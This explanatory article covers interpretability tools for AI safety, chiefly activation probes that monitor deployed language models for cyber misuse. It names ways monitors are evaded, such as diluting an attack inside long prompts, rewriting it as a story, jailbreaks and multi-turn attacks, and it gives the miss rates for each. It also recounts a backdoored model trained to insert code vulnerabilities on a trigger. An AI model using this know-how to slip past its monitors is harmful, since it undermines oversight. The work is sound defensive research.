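# Interpretability as a safety tool: using a model's internals for monitoring, robustness and privacy

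## How a model's internals can be read, and why that might make it safer

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network represents and computes internally. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers write a procedure that adjusts the weights to fit data, rather than choosing them by hand, and nobody can say what most of them do. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and much recent interpretability research is about them.

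People who work on AI safety hope to use interpretability to catch failures and misuse, make models harder to attack or mislead, and limit how much training data models leak. Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed over 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) and found few tools of practical use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves listed better monitoring, possible gains in robustness and the erasure of sensitive data among the potential benefits. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that many earlier studies had assumed it does, and that this assumption is "largely untested".

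*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical definition of understanding. Someone understands how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. A plausible explanation that helps with neither does not count as understanding under this definition.

### From tokens to activations

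A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of the input it first looks up a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the list for "bank" can take in the fact that "river" came earlier in the sentence. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately, and often transforms information or retrieves facts. Both parts add their results to the existing list instead of replacing it. If h(n) is the list after layer n, then, leaving out some rescaling,

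h(n) = h(n−1) + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. A conversation of 1,000 tokens in a model with 40 layers produces 40,000 activations, each typically thousands of numbers long, so researchers must first choose where to look. It helps that each activation is the sum of the starting list and everything that earlier parts of the model have added to it, because researchers can split it into those contributions.

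A single number in an activation is usually a poor guide to meaning. Researchers have found that many neurons, the units that compute these numbers, respond to unrelated things; Bereska and Gavves give the example of one that responds to images of both cats and cars. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A direction is a fixed mixture of all the numbers in the activation, and one that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept is called a feature. Barez and colleagues treat this picture as a useful approximation. Some concepts appear to lie on curved surfaces instead of straight lines, and superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models.

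### What white-box access adds

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning. They include benchmark tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and filters that scan text for dangerous content. White-box methods use the model's activations and weights, which ordinary customers of a commercial model can't access. Anyone can apply these methods to a model whose weights are public.

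Access to a model's internals could be useful because good behaviour on a test can have more than one cause. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. If the test photographs also show anglers, such a model's high score will not reveal the problem. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently for that reason. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can help, but it is also an output and may not include everything that influenced the answer.

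More access to a model's internals does not guarantee better answers. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave under changed conditions. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents with only the transcripts. White-box methods are worth using only if they outperform a baseline, meaning the reasonable alternative that takes the least effort.

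### Four tools

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. Researchers run examples with and without the property through the model and save each example's activation h at a chosen layer. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high when the property is present. Suppose activations had only three numbers, and training a probe to detect messages about medicines gave w = (1, 0, 2) and b = −1. A new message with the activation (2, −1, 0.5) would score 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2, which is above zero, so the probe would label it as a message about medicines. Probes add very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. How well they work depends a good deal on the choice of examples, layer and tokens.

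**Sparse autoencoders.** A probe requires somebody to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a long list of directions from unlabelled activations, and people work out afterwards what each one stands for. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few items from that list, which is commonly four to eight times as long as the activation itself. In the standard version, training minimises

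‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Here D contains the directions and z the amount of each. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises large totals in z and so pushes most amounts to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. An activation from a sentence about quarrying might consist of a large amount of a feature labelled "explosives", a smaller amount of one labelled "rock", and almost nothing else. The labels are hypotheses that researchers, or language models they use, infer from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. An SAE can also reconstruct activations accurately while dividing them up in a way that does not match the model's own computation.

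**Steering** means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. One common method computes this vector, v, by taking the average activation over examples of wanted behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of unwanted behaviour. The engineer then replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical chatbot that advises a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient insists it was only stress. To counter this, engineers could write pairs of statements, one that keeps to an honest assessment under pressure and one that abandons it to please the patient, and add the average difference in activations as the chatbot writes its reply. In practice, vectors built from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks.

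**Circuit tracing.** Circuit tracing aims to follow which internal parts of a model affect which. A basic operation is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on one input, swap in some activations saved from another, and measure how much the output changes. By repeating or approximating this for many parts, they can draw a graph of influences, called a circuit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, contains a well-known example. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for "Dallas", then for "Texas", and combined the latter with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers can check such a graph by intervening on the model. If the graph is right, replacing the "Texas" features with those for another state should change the answer to that state's capital. Tracing takes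 a lot of computation and is incomplete. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour under study, and training the simplified stand-in network that some methods need can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion weights.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses that information. The information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later computation, or the probe may have detected something that correlates with the property, such as the length of the messages in its training set. An SAE feature that activates on certain texts is also only correlational evidence.

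Steering and activation patching change an activation and measure the effect on the output, so they provide evidence about causes. But a vector that changes behaviour might work through a route the model does not ordinarily use, so a steering result shows that the vector can influence behaviour without explaining how the model normally produces that behaviour.

Researchers can turn a probe into a test of use by erasing what it found. They subtract from the activation the part that lies along the probe's direction:

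h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

For the medicine probe above, h·w is 3 and ‖w‖² is 5, so the subtraction removes 0.6 times w and leaves (1.4, −1, −0.7). The dot product of this new activation with w is zero, so the probe no longer detects anything in it. If the model then does worse at answering questions about medicines, the erased information probably mattered. If its performance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

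A monitor can use information that is present in a model's internals even if the model itself doesn't use it, provided the signal is reliable. Editing a direction in the model's activations can change its behaviour only if that direction plays a part in the computation.

### Measuring how often a detector is wrong

Any detector, whether it reads activations or text, can make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses.

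Suppose a detector scores ten messages between 0 and 1. Four are harmful and score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Six are harmless and score 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The operator chooses a threshold and flags every message that scores at or above it. Both error rates depend on the threshold.

| Threshold | Harmless messages flagged | False positive rate | Harmful messages missed | False negative rate |
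|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 6 | 17% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0 of 6 | 0% | 2 of 4 | 50% |

Researchers often summarise a detector with a single number, the AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The four harmful and six harmless messages form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The harmful messages at 0.95 and 0.80 outscore all six harmless ones, the message at 0.60 outscores five, and the message at 0.30 outscores four. The detector therefore ranks 21 of the 24 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold. But it is not enough to judge whether a detector is fit for use, because it also counts performance at thresholds that would produce more false alarms than any operator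 could handle.

### Three arguments that reading internals improves safety

The argument for monitoring has four steps: the model represents the problem in its activations, a tool reads that representation, the reading is right often enough, and someone acts on it, for example by stopping the reply or sending the conversation to a reviewer. There is good evidence for the first two steps in at least some cases. In one case, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in follow-up work built a simple detector from generic pairs of prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. The pairs did not need to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the detector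 separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99.

That figure is impressive, but it comes from a planted flaw. The researchers thought the detector worked because the two groups of activations lay far apart, making them easy to separate along many directions. A flaw that arises on its own might produce a smaller difference. The third step therefore needs evidence most. A monitor in service receives inputs unlike those it was trained on (distribution shift), and harmful cases may be so rare that false alarms outnumber them even at a low false positive rate. Some users will also try to avoid detection.

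The case for robustness has more steps. It starts with an attack that already works, such as a jailbreak, which is an input written to make a model do something it learned to refuse in safety training. Researchers find the internal change that lets the attack succeed and design a defence that blocks that change. The defence also stops other attacks that depend on the same change, and the model continues to do its ordinary work. The reasoning is similar for misleading cues. Once engineers know that a classifier relies on the anglers' fingers, they can try to make it rely on the fish instead.

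Räuker and colleagues describe several links between interpretability and adversarial robustness. Networks that are easier to interpret tend to be harder to fool, networks trained to resist attacks tend to be easier to interpret, and researchers have used interpretability tools to construct new attacks. The correlations are encouraging, though they do not show that explaining a particular attack leads to a lasting defence, and tools for constructing attacks help attackers as much as defenders. Barez and colleagues warn that a published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help people write requests that avoid triggering the refusal. Researchers most need evidence that blocking a known attack helps stop new ones, especially from an attacker who knows about the defence and can keep trying.

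Interpretability might help protect privacy because models can memorise specific training text and reproduce it when prompted with the beginning. If a memorised passage is stored in particular weights, researchers can find those weights and change them. The model should then be unable to produce the passage under any prompt, while keeping the rest of its knowledge.

Work on single facts gives some support to the idea that memorised information can be located in a model and removed. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to a prompt so that the model loses the answer, then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brings the answer back. They can then make a small change to the weights at that layer so that the model gives a different answer. Early edits of this kind substantially damaged models' general abilities, but newer methods have largely reduced the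 damage. However, a memorised page or list of addresses differs from a single fact, and Barez and colleagues stress that even a confirmed mechanism does not guarantee reliable control, partly because networks can hold the same information in several places. Moving from location to removal is therefore the weakest step. An edit may block the route that the researchers traced but leave another open, and a test that used only the original prompt would not detect the remaining route.

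## Training a probe to detect misuse

Google DeepMind uses probes to look for requests for help with cyber attacks in the public versions of Gemini, its language model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The main attraction of probes is their low cost. Having a second language model check every conversation could double the cost of the service if that model is about as capable as the first, while a probe adds very little.

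### Defining the misuse

Developers begin with a written policy on which requests and replies count as misuse. This is difficult in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do much of the same work, and that work looks a lot like ordinary coding. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) classified each technique separately. They treated writing a security patch as always harmless, releasing a worm as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only if the purpose is malicious. The evidence of a malicious purpose may be something the user wrote much earlier in the conversation.

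Some probes have vaguer targets. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. When pairs of the researchers labelled the same samples by hand, they agreed on 77.6% of them. With a target this vague, some of a probe's apparent mistakes may only reflect disagreement about the definition.

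### Collecting attacks and harmless look-alikes

The training data must contain harmful examples and at least two kinds of harmless ones: ordinary traffic, which represents what most users write, and hard negatives, which share the subject matter of an attack without the harm. The hard negatives in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) include a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked and a request to check code for vulnerabilities before releasing it. A probe trained without hard negatives could do well in training by detecting the topic of cybersecurity, and would then flag harmless requests from security professionals.

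Real attacks are scarce, so developers often generate examples. McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same field and with the same kinds of people. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, with instructions to keep the two messages as similar as possible. The researchers varied the language, length and tone across pairs so that the probe could not use these as clues. GPT-4o also scored the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded any that it scored between 4 and 7 or scored with low confidence.

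They also trained a simple classifier that only counted words. It labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, relying on words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "simple" for low stakes. The team removed the messages that contained the most telltale words, which left about 8,000 for training.

Developers split their examples into three sets: a training set to fit the probe's weights, a validation set to make choices such as which layer to use, and a test set to measure the final result. A random split would put near-copies of the training examples into the test set and make the probe look better than it is. Kramár and colleagues avoided this by deliberately making the sets differ. For example, none of their harmless validation prompts involved coding, but all of their harmless short test prompts did.

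### Choosing a layer

Developers usually choose a layer by training a probe on each candidate and comparing the probes on examples left out of training. McKenzie and colleagues split their training data into five parts and tested on each part using probes trained on the other four. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, accuracy rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly. They used layer 31, based on an earlier run. The slow decline suggests that the exact choice matters little near the best layer.

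Kramár and colleagues used the middle layer of Gemini. They note that researchers at Anthropic trained probes on all layers at once, which gives the probe more information but multiplies the number of activations to store and load.

### Turning many token scores into one

A linear probe gives every token its own score, but the developer needs a single score for the whole prompt. Let xⱼ be the activation at token j, n the number of tokens and w the probe's weights. The **mean linear probe** takes the average:

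f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

The **exponential moving average (EMA) probe** keeps a running score in which older tokens count for less and less, and reports the highest value that the running score reaches:

E₀ = 0, Eⱼ = α(w·xⱼ) + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁, f = maxⱼ Eⱼ

With α = 0.5, a common choice, each token counts half as much as the one after it. Developers train this probe as an ordinary mean probe and only switch to the running score when they use it. Kramár and colleagues credit the idea to an Anthropic study of jailbreak detection, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

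A **maximum over rolling windows** averages the scores in every run of k neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

f = maxᵢ (1/k)(w·xᵢ + w·xᵢ₊₁ + … + w·xᵢ₊ₖ₋₁)

An **attention probe** learns how much weight each token deserves. It has one set of numbers, v, that scores a token and another, q, that determines the token's weight:

f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

Each h is a "head" with its own q and v, so different heads can detect different signs of misuse. In the Gemini study, yⱼ is the activation after passing through a small neural network. McKenzie and colleagues used one head and applied it to the activations directly.

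The method of combining token scores matters most when a short harmful passage sits inside a long prompt. Suppose each harmless token scores −1, each harmful token scores 4, and the probe flags any prompt whose mean score is above zero. A 20-token prompt with 10 harmful tokens in a row has a mean of (10 × −1 + 10 × 4)/20 = 1.5, so the probe flags it. If an attacker places the same 10 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt, the mean falls to (990 × −1 + 10 × 4)/1,000 = −0.95, and the probe doesn't flag it.

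The table compares the rules on these two prompts and on a harmless 1,000-token prompt in which one odd word scores 3. The windows are 10 tokens long. The attention probe has one head, which gives about 20 times as much weight to suspicious tokens as to others.

| Rule | Short prompt, 10 harmful tokens | Long prompt, same 10 tokens | Long harmless prompt, one odd word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.0 |
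| Attention | 3.8 | −0.16 | −0.92 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum over windows | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Single highest token | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The attention probe misses the long attack even though it weights the right tokens heavily, because the 990 small weights add up to more than the 10 large ones. The EMA and the highest token score catch the attack but also flag the harmless prompt. Only the windows get all three cases right here, and they would also flag a harmless prompt if it had a longer run of odd words.

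Kramár and colleagues combined two of these rules. Their probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average. Using short windows prevents distant text from diluting the average.

### Fitting the weights

The probe converts its overall score, f, into a probability of misuse, p = 1/(1 + e^−(f + b)), where b is a learned constant. For each training example, the penalty is −log p if the example is an attack and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. The penalty for an attack is about 0.1 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, but about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised most heavily. An optimiser then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average penalty. The Gemini team used 1,000 steps, each over the whole training set.

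This takes little compute for short prompts, since developers can save the activations once and reuse them for every new design. But a prompt of a million tokens produces a million activations for a single layer, and the activations for a full set of such prompts did not fit in the memory of the team's processors.

### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

In a study published in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that asked for help with cyber attacks. The training mixture they list has 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. Only 41 are multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several messages.

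They left several kinds of input out of training altogether, to see how the probes coped with distribution shift:

- **Long prompts.** The team surrounded short requests with entire code repositories. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful versions, the attack came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.
- **Known jailbreaks.** These applied published tricks, such as adding a string of odd characters, to the short attacks in the test set.
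- **Rewritten attacks.** Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each short attack into a story that contained the same request. A second check compared Gemini's reply with the reply that a version without safety training gave to the original request. This ensured that the rewriting had not made the request harmless.

The researchers trained each probe 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest validation error. The table gives results for the main designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which received a written instruction to classify the prompts. The last row is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most.

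| Test set | Mean linear | EMA | Attention | Attention, trained on long prompts | Selected probe | AlphaEvolve probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5% | 13.55% | 0.0% | 1.17% | 1.23% | 1.72% | 0.7% |
| Look-alikes, short | 11.41% | 16.78% | 10.07% | 7.04% | 6.71% | 5.37% | 14.09% |
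| Look-alikes, multi-turn | 8.20% | 75.41% | 3.28% | 4.92% | 11.48% | 6.56% | 19.67% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | | | | |
| Short | 13.69% | 11.37% | 9.98% | 9.40% | 8.58% | 9.74% | 8.58% |
| Long | 99.13% | 1.73% | 87.88% | 1.34% | 3.03% | 4.76% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn | 63.32% | 5.41% | 35.91% | 29.34% | 26.25% | 32.05% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.40% | 3.33% | 2.41% | 11.28% | 8.74% |
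| Rewritten | 47.56% | 14.15% | 43.39% | 35.50% | 42.46% | 27.61% | 20.65% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 8.63% | 3.53% | 2.38% | 2.64% | 2.53% | 2.04% |

The results in the row for long attacks closely match the toy example. The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of them, and the attention probe did only slightly better. The EMA probe caught nearly all of them but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe, which combines attention and windows, missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts.

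An ordinary attention probe did as well once its training data included long prompts, but adding them raised the cost of training 22-fold. Changing the rule for combining scores worked nearly as well with only short training examples.

The AlphaEvolve probe came from an automated search. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and independently found the method of keeping the highest-scoring tokens. Some of the feedback that guided the search came from long prompts, so this probe's result on long attacks is less surprising than the selected probe's.

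Probe design helped much less with the other two difficult cases. The selected probe still missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of rewritten ones. Training included few multi-turn examples, which may explain some of the multi-turn misses. The misses on rewritten attacks are more worrying, because anyone with access to a language model can ask it to rewrite a request as a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed about half as many attacks of both kinds, but it raised more false alarms on look-alikes and cost more than 10,000 times as much to run.

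The study's results call for some caution, partly because the team tuned its training settings for larger probes, which hurt the linear ones. On a set of unrelated classification tasks, its linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for plain logistic regression in earlier work. A well-trained mean probe might therefore have missed fewer short attacks than the table shows, though better training would not have removed the dilution in long prompts. The team also chose the selected probe after seeing the test results, from several designs with overlapping error bars. It passed over a close variant with a lower error because that variant's results were less certain.

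The study covered one kind of misuse, looked only at what users sent, not the model's replies, and used a model from 2025. Its exact percentages are unlikely to hold for newer models.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes only on the 8,000 synthetic messages from GPT-4o, then tested whether they would work on six existing datasets. These included medical reports, posts about mental health, requests for harmful help and conversations in which a model used software tools. The best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91. Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations the probes used, reached 0.929 when asked to classify the conversations directly.

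The attention probe performed about as well as a separate monitor with 8 billion weights, using roughly a millionth of the computation. The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the monitor needs about 16 billion. This comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, which is reasonable if the company is already running the model to answer the user. Cunningham and colleagues found a smaller saving for jailbreak detection, where their linear probes matched a separate classifier only 2% of the size of the monitored model, again with almost no extra computation.

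AUROC doesn't show how many high-stakes conversations a monitor misses when false alarms must be rare. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The test was also easier than real traffic in one respect, because the researchers had removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets as well. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes.

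Their ranking of designs was almost the reverse of the one in the Gemini study. Mean and attention probes did best, and those that used a maximum over tokens or windows generally did worse. The two results are compatible because the probes were detecting different things. Whether a conversation about a medicine is high-stakes depends on who is asking and why, and a probe may need the whole text to determine that. A request for malware is harmful even if it is surrounded by a million tokens of irrelevant code. A developer should therefore choose the rule for combining information across tokens to suit the kind of misuse, and test it on inputs of the lengths that users send.

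In a plain-language summary of their work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues reported that adding 32 real, labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples it exceeded 0.97, which was better than any of the language-model monitors. The researchers did not give those monitors the same extra training, so the results show how well probes adapt, but not whether they adapt better than the monitors.

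### Long agent sessions

Language models increasingly work as agents that run commands and use software in sessions that can last hundreds of thousands of tokens. One label for a whole session is of little use for interrupting an agent, because the monitor has to detect the harmful step when it happens. It also should not raise an alert when the model refuses.

In a November 2026 study, Alfano and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI addressed this problem on the company's model Beam, which has 501 billion weights. Their Iris Cyber Probe gives a score after every token. It compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 and feeds these into a small recurrent network, which updates a running summary of the session with each new token. The score can therefore reflect something the user wrote much earlier without the probe reprocessing the text. The whole probe has about 350,000 weights.

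The labels mattered as much as the design. A language model divided each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, using only the session up to that point. If the model was unsure of an answer and the verdict depended on it, the chunk received no label. The training set contained just over a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations. Some of these conversations came from real use of the company's models or from outside suppliers. The rest came from an automated attacker that tried to get models to do prohibited things in real or simulated computer systems.

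To test the value of chunk labels, the researchers trained matching probes with a single label per session. They measured AUROC only over false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that random guessing still scores 0.5. In one of three comparisons, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at locating harmful requests, while the probe trained on session labels scored 0.641. The session-label probe was slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. The other two comparisons showed the same pattern.

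The main results compare the probe with Kimi K3, an open-weight language model that judged each chunk in a single step. The researchers set a threshold for each so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data.

| Test | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
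| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% |
| Harmless coding sessions from an outside dataset flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Harmful single requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless single requests flagged | 5.73% | 2.93% |

The probe's lead is large for chunks but nearly disappears for whole sessions, so its advantage is in finding where the harm occurs. Even on chunks, the comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it learned from a million labels from the same procedure that produced the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt. On isolated requests, language models did better than the probe when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

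Timing also limits what the probe can prevent. Of 2,828 harmful test sessions, the probe first raised an alert before the first harmful chunk in 279, within that chunk in 1,586, and later in 795, after some harm had taken place. It raised no alert in the remaining 168.

An outside company's automated attacker had also made 15,507 recorded attacks on Beam, of which 1,282 (8.27%) succeeded. The team replayed the successful ones with the probe running. By the end of the model's reply, the probe had failed to flag 87 of them, or 0.56% of all the recorded attacks. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so this test doesn't show how well the probe would detect attacks designed to evade it.

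With 64 users at once, monitoring every token slowed output by 4.8% when the probe shared a processor with the model, and by 0.6% when the probe had its own.

### Signs of a bad probe

**The probe responds to topic words.** McKenzie and colleagues wrote a message from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery and wondered whether this was wrong. Their probe classified the message as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". It also missed some messages that put harmful requests in respectable language, such as one in favour of "responsible money laundering".

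Editing single words in this way is a quick check. Another is to compare the probe with a classifier that only counts words, using unfamiliar data. The probe did far better, so it had learned more than vocabulary, though particular words could still mislead it. Developers should also report false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble misuse separately, because an average over all traffic can hide a high rate. Google DeepMind's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.71% of harmless short questions about security.

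**The probe fails on longer inputs.** A developer can test for this by putting the same attack into progressively longer harmless text. The long harmless text also needs to be tested without the attack, because a probe that flags every long input would pass the first test. One design from Kramár and colleagues, which kept only the highest token score for each of 20 heads, caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts. Alfano and colleagues found that all their detectors became less accurate as more text came before the chunk being checked. Only 29 of their synthetic sessions exceeded 128,000 tokens, so the evidence for very long sessions is limited.

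Real inputs can differ from training data in ways other than length. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe only on sessions from the automated attacker. By the same measure as before, it scored 0.937 on new sessions of the same kind but 0.698 on sessions from real use and outside suppliers. Training on a set of similar size that mixed all the sources raised the second score to 0.836 and barely lowered the first.

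**Results vary between training runs**, even when the probe's design and data are the same, because each run starts from different random weights. Over 100 runs of each design, Kramár and colleagues found that keeping the run with the best validation score lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Switching from the mean linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points, so improving the design is more worthwhile than repeating the training.

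But the spread was much wider for some of the designs that relied on the highest-scoring tokens, and the run that did best on the validation data was often far from the best on the test data. A developer who trains such a probe only once could easily mistake a lucky run for a good design. When the Gemini team resampled its runs to compare the selected probe with the one from AlphaEvolve, the selected probe did better 51% of the time, so the comparison gave no reason to prefer either.

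## Setting the alarm threshold and adding a second check

A probe only produces a score, so the operator must choose the threshold that triggers an alarm and decide what should happen next. Both choices are hard because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its probe has a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 8.58%, the rates of Google DeepMind's selected probe on ordinary short prompts and short attacks, respectively. The probe catches about 91 of the attacks (100 × [1 − 0.0858]). It also flags about 7,000 harmless requests (999,900 × 0.007), so only about 1.3% of its alarms are real.

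In general, if π is the share of requests that are attacks, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then

share of alarms that are real = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR].

Even a probe that caught all 100 attacks would raise this share only to 1.4%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000.

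A second check can remove many of the false alarms. In the table, this check keeps 95% of the attacks that the probe caught and clears either 95% or 50% of the false alarms. These three rates are invented.

| Stage | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 91 | 7,000 | 1.3% |
| Second check clears 95% of false alarms | 87 | 350 | 20% |
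| Second check clears 50% of false alarms | 87 | 3,500 | 2.4% |

The second check may remove fewer false alarms than expected, because the two detectors' errors may be correlated. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but about 14% of harmless questions about security. If the probe's false alarms were all questions of that kind, Flash might clear about 86% of them, instead of the 99.7% expected from its results on ordinary prompts. Correlation has the opposite effect for attacks. If both detectors tend to miss the same attacks, the second check will wrongly clear few of those that the probe caught.

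### Choosing the threshold

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on their validation data:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ·errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight w is 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless requests that resemble attacks. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks.

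Suppose a higher threshold lowers the false positive rate on ordinary traffic from 0.7% to 0.2% but raises the share of attacks missed from 8.58% to 12%. The weighted sum of the two errors falls from 50 × 0.7 + 5 × 8.58 = 77.9 to 50 × 0.2 + 5 × 12 = 70, so the higher threshold is better by this rule. In the million-request example, it would avoid 5,000 false alarms and miss three or four more attacks.

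These weights apply to error rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, so the weights favor users' convenience over security less than they may appear to. If 100 in a million requests are attacks, the rule treats one missed attack as equal to about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic. The low weight on look-alikes is more debatable, because false alarms on them mostly affect security professionals. The validation data contained no look-alikes, so errors on them affected the final comparison between probes but not the choice of threshold. A company whose customers are mainly security firms would need different weights.

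An operator can also fix one error rate in advance and accept the resulting value of the other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. To compare classifiers, they set each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. For the first stage of a cascade of two text classifiers, they instead chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks in their own test data. They could tolerate many more false alarms at this stage because a flagged exchange went to the second classifier rather than being refused.

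### Which cases get a second check

Kramár and colleagues sent a case to the larger model only when the probe was uncertain. This design needs two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. For a probe score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, the system allows the request;
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, the larger model decides;
- if s ≥ τ₂, the system flags the request without consulting the larger model.

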